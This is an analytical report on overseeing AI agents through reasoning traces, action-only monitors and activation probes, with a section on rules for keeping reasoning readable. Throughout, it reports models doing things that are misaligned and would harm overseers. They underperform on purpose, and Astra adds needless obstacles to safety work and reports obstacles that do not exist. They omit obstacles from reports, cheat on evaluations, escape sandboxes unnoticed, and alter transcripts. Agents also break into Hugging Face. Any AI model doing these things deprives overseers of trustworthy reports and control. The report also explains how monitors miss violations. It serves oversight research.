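Candour matters less when the agent has made an honest mistake. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists such mistakes among the things an overseer may need to detect. If the coding agent wrongly believes that the specification requires rounding down, it has no reason to leave that belief out of its trace, and the programmer can correct it as soon as she reads it.

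A trace adds most when the actions reveal very little. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a model that listed all ten correct answers to a test question in its trace, then submitted only five, two of which it had deliberately made wrong. An examiner who saw only the submission would have concluded that the model was mediocre.

### Monitors with and without the trace

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, tries to measure the value of traces by testing how well a monitor can predict a property of the agent's behaviour that the overseer cares about. It uses three types of test. For the coding agent, an intervention test would add the colleague's comment about out-of-date outputs to some runs and ask the monitor whether the comment had affected the edit. A process test would ask which of several possible methods the agent had used.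 An outcome-property test would ask whether the agent had cheated, which researchers can establish separately from the result.

Monitors that could read traces did better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor. The researchers judged most of the models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Part of the advantage of reading traces is unsurprising, because a final answer rarely shows whether a hint influenced it. The comparison is more informative for misconduct that is also visible in the actions.

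The UK AI Security Institute got less from models' reports when it examined cheating on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. It put five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated by breaking a stated rule or going outside the bounds of the task, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When the institute asked them about it, they both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Some wrote hardly any reasoning for the step where they cheated. In other cases, a model considered in its trace whether an action would count as cheating and then did it anyway.

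The institute does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but their answers can still mislead people who rely on them. At that rate of admission, a denial from the coding agent would deserve about as much weight as a clean trace in the top row of the table. The institute itself combines a language-model monitor with manual review.

### Results for the Astra models

GPT-6 Astra leaves incriminating material out of its traces more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it sometimes writes very little. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in some tests Astra produced substantially less reasoning after OpenAI's researchers told it that somebody was monitoring its trace. At the highest reasoning settings, some of its successful simulated attacks contained only tool commands and no trace. In those cases, a monitor with access to both traces and actions has no more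 to read than one with access only to actions.

An overseer could treat an empty trace as evidence. If agents with the suspect goal edited the tests without writing anything in 30% of runs, and honest agents did so in 5%, an empty trace would raise the programmer's 24% to about 65%. But this works only if honest agents usually write something before such an edit, and the institute's July tests suggest that models vary a good deal in how much they write at a given step.

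OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors. The findings therefore measure what the model can do when asked, which may differ greatly from what it does unprompted. The trade site Forkast adds that, according to the system card, Astra is easier than Sol to monitor from its actions alone. If so, an overseer who reads both traces and actions has lost less ability to monitor the model than the results for traces suggest.

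OpenAI also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. The company presents this as an improvement in the model's behaviour, which it may well be, but the number of flags also depends on how often the monitor notices misbehaviour. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80% of the cases, Sol would get 80 flags. A successor would get 40 flags if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor still caught 80%, or if it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 40%. To distinguish these cases, OpenAI needs tests in which it knows independently what the model did. It has some, and they also show Astra staying within its authorised scope more reliably than Sol.

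Astra's weaker work on safety research shows how much a monitor can miss even with both sources. OpenAI's researchers noticed Astra adding unnecessary prerequisites, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. thezvi reports that the company's monitors did not flag this as misalignment. The traces usually contained at most a brief expression of ethical doubt. The comparison on matched tasks established the pattern, and the gap grew by half when Astra was instructed to be careful. A single session would have looked like ordinary bad work, and reading its trace would not have helped much.

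According to OpenAI's summary, which thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work afterward. A programmer who reads only the closing message might conclude that a task went smoothly when the log contains three failed attempts.

All these results come from tests, and models often write that they suspect they are being tested. In a study OpenAI published in November 2026, six models did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes the researchers examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Exame, which reports the figures, notes that they count only suspicions expressed in text. If models behave or write differently when they suspect a test, a monitor's score in the laboratory may be a poor guide to how well it works in real use.

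### What action-only monitors miss

Observers can instead ignore what machines write and watch what they do. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that the UK AI Security Institute published in May 2026, draws on interviews with 25 experts and a review of research on overseeing AI systems. Taylor's summary of the report describes monitoring only actions as a minimum, which works where harmful actions are obviously incriminating but is not sufficient on its own.

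The institute's test results, published in December, suggest that this floor is getting lower. In one experiment, models tried to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor examined their actions but not their reasoning. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out in the least protected sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%. The newest model tested, from a developer the institute did not name, reached 32%.

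Those percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs. Undetected escapes therefore made up about 16% of all its runs. The institute also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated series of actions, which is roughly what we would expect of traces, given the argument from necessity. Long, elaborate misconduct gives an observer more chances to notice something, whichever record the observer reads.

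UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts disagree about whether watching actions could still be enough to prevent harm. Those who think it could be enough would combine the monitor with control measures, such as blocking a suspicious action, undoing it, or having the model produce another one in its place. In the running example, the programmer could refuse every edit to a test file until she had looked at it. She wouldn't need to know why the agent wanted the edit, but she would spend time checking many reasonable ones. Such measures are less useful when nobody can undo the action, or when its harm isn't visible in the action itself.

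### A monitor that did worse with the trace

Adding a reasoning trace to a record of actions can make a monitor miss more violations. In one experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra acted as a monitor and read records of simulated tasks in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it read only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning trace.

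The result appears in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which, according to Exame, gives neither the number of records compared nor a reason for the decline. Chance could explain much of the difference if there were 20 or 30 records, but very little if there were several hundred. The figures also cover only violations. If the monitor raised many fewer false alarms when it had the trace, it may have become less likely to flag records in general, and an overseer could partly correct that by lowering the threshold for flagging.

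If the decline was real, the monitor used the text badly. An ideal observer who applied Bayes' rule with accurate likelihoods would not, on average, make worse decisions with more evidence, because she could always ignore it.

One possible explanation is that the trace persuaded the monitor. If the coding agent writes a long argument that the expected outputs must be out of date, the monitor might accept an edit it would otherwise have flagged. The monitor should treat the argument as evidence of honesty only if honest agents write such arguments more often than dishonest ones, and experiments have already produced models that readily write false justifications. Even when an agent is fairly candid, a clean trace should be only weak evidence against what its actions clearly suggest. When the programmer had confirmed in advance that the tests were correct, the edit alone put the probability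 of the suspect goal at 76%. A clean trace from the top row of the table would lower that only to about 61%.

Other research suggests persuasion but does not prove that it happened here. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. In the institute's simulation, the monitor caught 81% of the violations from the actions alone, so the reasoning was not the main clue, and the monitor apparently gave the reasoning more weight than better evidence.

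Another hypothesis is that the two models share blind spots. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that overseers typically use one frontier model to monitor another, and here both came from the same family. The institute also identified the risk that related models will fail on the same cases. Shared blind spots would easily explain why the monitor missed some violations. It is less clear that they would explain the increase, since the same monitor read the same kind of actions in both conditions. They would explain it if the blind spot concerned arguments, and GPT-6.2 Astra tended to accept the ones GPT-6 Astra had accepted.

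A monitor from another company would be a good test of this. But OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Researchers could also easily test for persuasion by replacing each trace with irrelevant text of the same length. This would show whether the argument convinced the monitor or the extra text distracted it.

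Until someone runs those tests, an overseer can use two monitors, one that reads only the actions and one that reads both the actions and the trace, and let either raise an alarm. If the first monitor performed as it did in the simulation, the pair would miss at most 19% of the violations, however persuasive the traces were. But the pair could raise more false alarms than either monitor alone. If the monitors wrongly flagged 5% and 4% of honest runs, together they could flag as many as 9%.

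The earlier evidence that traces help is still valid. Exame mentions other tests in which a monitor that read the trace found problems that one seeing only the actions could not detect. But this result means that an overseer should measure the benefit for the particular monitor and machine in use.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark left the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes the agents' purpose as reconnaissance to find out how they could get away with cheating on the evaluation. An investigator who knew only about the intrusion might have suspected theft or sabotage instead.

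That purpose affects what OpenAI should change. If agents break into a company to steal something, the obvious response is to protect what they were after. If they break in because they expect a scorer to judge them, developers also have to look at how they reward and evaluate agents, since the next attempt could target any system that seems to contain information about the scoring.

According to Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, investigators from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI. Their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning, and a message board the agents had used to communicate. The board was another kind of report, since its messages were written for other agents and not for an overseer.

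The same transcripts also gave investigators a reason to distrust them. METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify, edit or delete their transcripts, because they wrongly believed that a scorer existed and would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated had been successfully altered in places. All the alterations it found were small, but it could not rule out having missed better ones. Investigators still learned of the agents' interest in altering the transcripts from the transcripts themselves, so the concealment was far from complete.

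According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra agents tried on other occasions to alter their records and weaken the monitoring of internal work. The outlet adds that the reasoning remained transparent in those cases and that METR found no evidence that any reasoning had been successfully altered. As a precaution, overseers need something outside the agent to keep the log, as they do for declared plans.

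The physicist Barak Shoshany cited the incident as proof that containment and monitoring don't work. Henry objects that nobody had tried monitoring, because OpenAI's trace monitor was not running on these agents. In its report on the breach, OpenAI claims that the monitor it had since deployed would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. In an update before Astra's release, the company also wrote that its retrospective tests suggest its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident.

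Both claims are plausible, and a warning of more than a day would have been very useful. But they are a company's assessment of its own monitor, made after everyone knew what had happened. The agents put some effort into dealing with a scorer that did not exist, and they might have put more into dealing with a real monitor. The claims also don't distinguish what the traces would have added from what the actions alone would have revealed. An action-only monitor might have raised the same alarm, though the security team would have learned less from it about what the agents were looking for.

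Since the incident, OpenAI has extended monitoring to all its internal deployments in which models use tools, and to most others.

### Readings of internal activity

A model's internal activity is a third source of evidence about its intentions, besides its actions and its own reports. Observers can read its activations, the lists of numbers that its layers pass to one another. These are not reports, because the model does not write them for a reader. Observers must still infer an intention from them, but activations are much closer to the computation than behaviour is. In the Hugging Face incident, no investigator read the main model's internal activity, as far as Henry could establish from the published reports. METR could not question the model afterwards either.

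The simplest tool is a linear probe. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it with an imaginary network of three artificial neurons. Researchers have the network process many texts about cats, and average the activity to get (0.8, 0, 0.35). These numbers define a direction, and the probe measures how far any new activity lies along it:

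score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃

where w is the direction and a the new activity. If a new text produces the activity (0.7, 0.1, 0.4), the score is 0.56 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.70, so the network is probably processing something about cats. Activity of (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores only 0.08. A real model has thousands of numbers in place of three, but the arithmetic is the same and costs very little, so a probe can run continuously while an agent works.

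Goodfire, a company that studies and sells tools for analysing models, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. Such a probe appeals to the programmer because it doesn't depend on the agent's candour. Suppose it fires in 60% of test edits by an agent with the suspect goal and 5% of those by an honest one. If an agent with that goal writes incriminating passages only 5% of the time, a clean trace lowers her estimate that the agent has the goal by just one percentage point, to 23%. Her estimate then rises to 78% if the probe fires and falls to 11% if it doesn't.

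Anthropic has used similar directions both to read a model's activity and to change it. Henry describes an experiment from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model took the harmful option in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80% it said it suspected a test. The researchers found directions that seemed to represent this suspicion, for example by comparing the activity for "The following is a fictional scenario" with that for "The following is a real scenario". They then pushed the model's activity away from these directions. The model mentioned the suspicion less often and, with some of the directions, took the harmful option in up to 8% or 9% of cases, though most settings gave between 0% and 5%. Random directions had neither effect.

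An observer who saw only the behaviour would have estimated a rate of zero. Anthropic's researchers do not conclude that the model had been scheming. They think that recognising a test mostly reminded it of its principles, and even the worst result was no worse than its predecessor's 11%. The experiment is still a direct way to study agents that behave well only when they expect someone to check, a problem that ordinary observation cannot detect.

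Probes test for something researchers have chosen in advance, whereas Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which The Decoder describes, are meant to put whatever is in a model's activations into words. One part turns the activations into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. The two are trained to make the reconstruction close to the original. In an audit, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail an engineer and never mentioned in its trace that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "safety evaluation context". The method found signs of test recognition more than 5% of the time in ten of 16 evaluations, although the model's own text almost never mentioned it in most of them.

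The training rewards descriptions that allow the numbers to be reconstructed accurately, whether or not the descriptions are true. A description could contain enough detail for that and still include plausible inventions, and plausible human reports have misled people before. To check a description, researchers have to change the activity it describes and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

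A probe can also detect a concept correctly and still mislead observers about the agent's intention. Henry, who builds probes, says that his detect the presence of concepts, not intent. An agent that considers editing the tests and decides against it must still represent the idea of cheating, so a probe for that idea could fire on an honest agent. Observers would then need the agent's actions to interpret the probe. A direction may also not keep its meaning. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in an older language model that seemed to encode one simple concept, but the pattern did not hold on a different set of texts. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams mapped the concepts in the same model and got different maps, and using such maps for practical tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods.

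In its May report, the UK AI Security Institute calls internal readings a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Developers are beginning to use simple probes in some products, but more advanced methods remain experimental. The institute rated the reasoning trace as the most informative source at the time, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

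The independence of the sources therefore matters more than the accuracy of any one of them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Henry quotes, argues that a reading of internal activity adds value even if it misses a lot, as long as it contains some signal and tends to fail on different cases from the other safeguards. A probe that misses 40% of cheating would be a weak monitor on its own. If it were combined with a trace monitor that misses half, the two would together miss 20% if their failures were independent, and 40% if the trace monitor also missed every case the probe missed.

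A more immediate limitation is that reading activations requires access to the model, which outsiders seldom have for the most capable systems. Developers have that access, but they also control the training. If they included a probe's alarms in the reward, they could train the model to evade the probe, which is the same problem that arises with penalising traces. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which a probe's detection rate fell to zero, although only when the adversary had access to the probe or control over the model's training.

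## Whether readable reasoning should be required

Developers currently decide whether their models' reasoning stays readable, but a rule could limit that choice. The first rules about what machines should reveal were meant for robots. In 2011 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British research funder, published its Principles of Robotics. The fourth principle forbids designs that deceive vulnerable users and says of robots that "their machine nature should be transparent".

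That principle concerns what a robot is, not what it is trying to do. A delivery robot that everybody recognises as a robot complies with it even if nobody can tell where it is going. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2016), in *Why is my robot behaving like that?*, point out that a manufacturer could even comply by putting technical documentation online, which users would then have to find and understand. They wanted users to be able to ask a running robot for an accurate account of its goals, its progress towards them, what it senses and how reliable it is. The live diagram they tested with R5 did part of this.

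The engineering association IEEE went further about a decade later with standard 7001, which sets graded levels of transparency in autonomous systems for different groups, including users and accident investigators. For users, the lower levels require documentation and training material. Higher levels require the machine to explain on request what it has just done, and still higher ones require it to explain what it would do in a situation the user describes. The BDI delivery robot could answer the first question from its stored plans. A language model could answer both fluently without naming the reasons it acts on, so a grade for the kind of explanation a machine offers does not show whether the explanation is faithful.

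### The case for a requirement

Neither rule deals with the text a language model writes on its way to an action. The argument for requiring developers to keep that text readable has four premises:

1. Readable reasoning gives overseers evidence they would otherwise lack.
2. Competition will erode it.
3. Keeping it costs less than losing it.
4. No substitute is ready.

The Hugging Face investigation is the best-known support for the claim about evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, who led Redwood Research's part in it, wrote that a lack of reasoning traces "would have greatly undermined our investigation", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*

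Critics can reply that requiring readable traces would give false assurance, because a readable trace can still mislead. GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as a monitor, missed more violations when it could read the full trace than when it saw only the actions. A requirement might add to the problem, because a manager has less reason to doubt a product that meets a legal standard. This is a good objection to treating a clean trace as proof that the machine behaved well, but a weaker one to keeping traces, since the programmer can insist on a trace and still lock the test file. A sensible rule would therefore also require tests of how much the traces help.

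Competition may make each developer hesitate to pay for readable reasoning unless it knows that its rivals will too. Suppose two developers each earn 10 if both keep it. If one switches to a cheaper, less readable design, it earns 12 and its rival earns 6. If both switch, each earns 8, because both have lost a safeguard they valued. Each developer earns more by switching, whatever its rival does, but if both switch, they earn less than if neither had. Davies and Bearman expect published figures to help, since each developer could see that the other had not switched.

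But if other people bore most of the harm, both developers could earn 11 after switching, and they would have no reason to hold each other back. Publishing figures would then do little unless customers or governments reacted to them.

There is some sign that reasoning traces are becoming harder to monitor at all three leading American developers, though not to the same extent. Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, but says that the model's traces are still legible and informative, and that it has no more control over them than Gemini 3.1 Pro had over traces of the same length. Anthropic reports a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1's control over its traces.

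Opponents of a requirement say it would deprive developers of useful techniques such as recurrent depth. Understanding AI gives the example of a model whose 100 layers run twice. It might reason nearly as well as a model with 200 layers while needing less memory, which makes it cheaper to run. A developer who could not use the technique would have to pay for the larger model or sell a weaker one, while rivals outside the rule would not. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were just over four months behind the leading closed American models. Many of these open-weight models come from China. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told the same outlet that many of the safety concerns are sincere, but that American companies with cheaper competitors close behind also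 have a commercial interest in the rules.

It is hard to establish whether the benefits of keeping reasoning readable outweigh the lost capability. Outsiders do not know how much Astra gained from its design, and the harm from losing readable traces depends on incidents that have not happened yet. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, with Cullen O'Keefe, 2026) holds that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability. Few developers would accept that position without exceptions, because it would rule out a large gain in capability for a tiny loss of readability.

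Readable reasoning can also be misused if outsiders see it. Competitors could train their own models on a developer's raw traces, and a trace sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. These are reasons not to publish traces, but a developer can keep traces readable without publishing them. Davies and Bearman would limit access to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. Details of a model's architecture are harder to share safely, because a single leaked sentence can reveal a design. Anthropic has said it would generally seek to share such details with outside evaluators when the details are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but it also warns of a high risk of accidental leaks.

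Some hope that reading a model's internal activity could replace reading its written reasoning. If that worked well enough, a rule requiring readable text would protect an obsolete method and might discourage better designs. Understanding AI reports that this research has so far produced few practical techniques for supervising what models do. Davies and Bearman write that there is not yet a validated tool for translating reasoning that a model does in internal numbers. These are reasons to keep reasoning in text for now, and a rule could include a condition for ending the requirement. Davies and Bearman would give reasoning traces less priority if monitors came to work as well without them.

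### The dispute at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, three of OpenAI's safety researchers got into a dispute with the company over this question. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were listed first on the 2025 paper that described monitorability as fragile and recommended that developers consider it in design decisions.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledging in the system card "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its reasoning. According to Gizmodo, the company was confident in releasing it because internal tests showed that Astra was less likely to try to evade its security restrictions. In the card, OpenAI also said it would not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit", which it did not define. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that models' thoughts would keep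 getting harder to monitor.

OpenAI's reasoning has some merit, since a model that misbehaves less often gives a monitor less to catch. Tom's Hardware describes an internal test of computer use in which 18.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's outcomes were misaligned, compared with 3.4% of Astra's. If monitors missed 10% of Sol's misaligned outcomes (a hypothetical figure), they would have to miss about 55% of Astra's for as many to go unnoticed. But this argument relies on the 3.4% rate holding outside the test, and monitoring is one of the main ways to find out whether it does. These rates also count a small lapse the same as a break-in.

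Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and their colleague Jasmine Wang. Each reported being given a different reason. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He regarded talking to METR as his job because he had been OpenAI's main technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. The reason given to Wang was her access to an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked for its removal, and that when she opened a sensitive message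 by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models and to let its researchers keep talking openly with outside experts. They argued that companies "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability" as long as they rely on it for safety. The researchers believed that their campaign had cost them their jobs, and they denied being the source for The Information's report on Astra's architecture. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments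 to preserve monitorability. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI responded the next day in a statement printed at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and agreed with the letter that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

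The reasons for the dismissals remain contested, and outsiders cannot determine them while OpenAI does not describe the further breach. The company's professed agreement with the letter's requests is weak evidence of its intentions because, as thezvi observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it would have expressed strong support for them whether or not it meant it. A clean reasoning trace from an agent with little candour is weak evidence for the same reason.

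The two sides may also mean different things by "preserving monitorability". Korbak himself had attributed Astra's decline to greater intelligence, not to changes in its architecture. OpenAI's November study, which found that better pretraining improves the reasoning models can do without a trace, partly supports this. Read literally, the letter's request would therefore restrict ordinary progress as well as unusual designs. The request also applies only while a company relies on monitorability, so a developer could escape it by declaring that this was no longer the case, unless somebody checked what had replaced the traces.

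### Five conditions for useful monitoring

Any rule needs a way to tell whether monitorability is being preserved. Davies and Bearman treat useful monitoring as a chain of five conditions and, for each condition, propose an indicator that developers should report.

| Condition | Indicator | How it could fail with the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| The trace exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Outside access to raw traces and to details of the architecture | The agent edits the tests and writes almost nothing |
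| The trace is in readable human language | A legibility score from 0 to 4 | The trace is in a shorthand nobody can follow |
| The trace is faithful | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test | The trace blames outdated tests, but the agent wanted a quick pass |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor | The monitor accepts a long argument for the edit |
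| The trace adds something to a record of actions | The difference in detection with and without the trace | The edit alone would have raised the alarm |

Good results on four of the conditions cannot make up for failure on the remaining one. As a monitor, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra caught 81% of violations from actions alone but only 49% with the trace. The last indicator would therefore have been minus 32 percentage points, however legible the traces were. Davies and Bearman ask developers to include a test in which the trace contains biased reasoning, which might expose this kind of failure before a monitor is deployed.

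Readability is already a practical concern. In October, OpenAI published a report about agents that had interfered with its monitoring, and included "plain-language interpretations" beside extracts from the traces. Davies and Bearman presume it did this because readers would have struggled with the originals.

They chose the indicators from 21 candidates, which they scored from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including how informative each one is and whether an outsider could verify it. Pressure on the trace during training got the top score for informativeness, and they call it the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning. But it got the lowest score for outside verification, and they left it out. The five indicators can therefore show that traces have become worse, but not that a developer's training made them worse. The scores are rough, since Davies and a co-author of the original version assigned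 them and only the ends of the scale are defined.

Davies and Bearman found in their audit that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all fully reported one of the five indicators, the difference that traces make to detection, but only partly reported the other four. They conclude that reporting all five is feasible because at least one developer has reported each. That is somewhat generous, because no developer has fully reported any of the other four. Even the full reports can't be used to rank the companies, because each company ran its own tests, with different tasks and measures.

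Davies and Bearman deliberately do not prescribe particular tests, partly because developers could train their models to do well on them. But this lets a developer choose tests that suit its model, and it leaves in place the lack of comparability that Davies and Bearman criticize. Having outside evaluators choose the tests and keep some of them secret would deal with both problems.

They also concede that disclosure did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra, even after the decline it reported drew a good deal of criticism. They take this to suggest that reputational pressure alone may not be enough.

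### What each kind of rule could verify

| Rule | What outsiders could check | What they would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Whether the developer reports the figures, and which way they move | How the developer produced them |
| Voluntary commitment | Whether the developer stays within a stated limit | Nearly everything, if the limit is vague |
| Outside access | The figures themselves, for the models and records within the agreed scope | Anything outside the scope |
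| Design rule | Whether the architecture stays within the limit, given access to it | Whether the model's traces are candid |

GPT-6.2 Astra is a useful test of all four. Disclosure informed the public of the decline, as intended, but left the decision with OpenAI. The company's promise to stop at a limit is voluntary, and outsiders cannot verify it because it specifies no number. When Astra proved better than its predecessor at evading trace monitoring in some tests, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had reached the limit.

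A design rule could cap "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, whose proposal Davies and Bearman describe, want developers to report this depth with outside verification. In the squaring example, it was four steps for the original network and eight when the network ran its layers twice. A cap would guard against a future model that does most of its reasoning internally, but it would probably not have affected Astra. By Pachocki's account, Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth, so it would have met a cap set at twice GPT-4's depth, and its monitorability still fell.

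Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, whose proposal Davies and Bearman also summarise, would require any developer that departed from written reasoning to show that its models were no harder to monitor as a result. This comes closer to what overseers care about, but somebody independent has to judge the evidence.

Outside access could make that possible, and it has precedents. Developers gave METR raw reasoning traces from internal models for a pilot risk assessment earlier in 2026. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can get access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using records of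 training attempts, which would normally include reasoning traces.

Apollo's assignment is the most relevant to readable reasoning. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims, including that training gave models no incentive for subversion and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Davies and Bearman left out training incentives because outsiders could not verify them. An assessor inside the company, with access to records of how it intervened in training, may be able to verify them, and might also notice if a grader had accidentally been given access to reasoning traces.

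The terms limit what the public will learn. thezvi quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, and thezvi notes that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Korbak, Balesni and Wang called the arrangement a retreat from that pledge. OpenAI says these agreements are a first phase and that it is trying to balance deep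 access with security and confidentiality.

The dismissals matter here too, whatever their cause, because an assessor learns a great deal from talking to staff, who will say less if they do not know what they may share. The letter contains a request for OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Doing so would take little effort and would improve any system of outside access.

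On this evidence, a requirement is easiest to defend if it specifies a result and lets developers choose the design. Before deploying a model whose safety depends partly on monitors reading its reasoning traces, a developer would have to let outside assessors run tests of their own choosing to confirm that the monitors still catch enough misbehavior. A developer that claimed not to need traces would have to show the assessors what had replaced them. Someone would still have to decide how much is enough, and the assessors would need more freedom than OpenAI's first agreements give them.

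### Laws and commitments by December 2026

In the United States, existing rules address readable reasoning indirectly. California's law on advanced AI, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as Tam explains in *United States*. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Bills in Congress would require independent audits and tests before deployment, but none had become law by late November. Tam lists no duty to keep a model's reasoning readable, though a developer could include one in its own framework.

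The main signed commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary and lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. In early December the companies agreed on dates for carrying it out. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, by 31 December 2026 they are to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for controls that monitor their models' alignment and keep the models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. As Reuters describes these terms, a company could meet them with a monitor that reads only actions.
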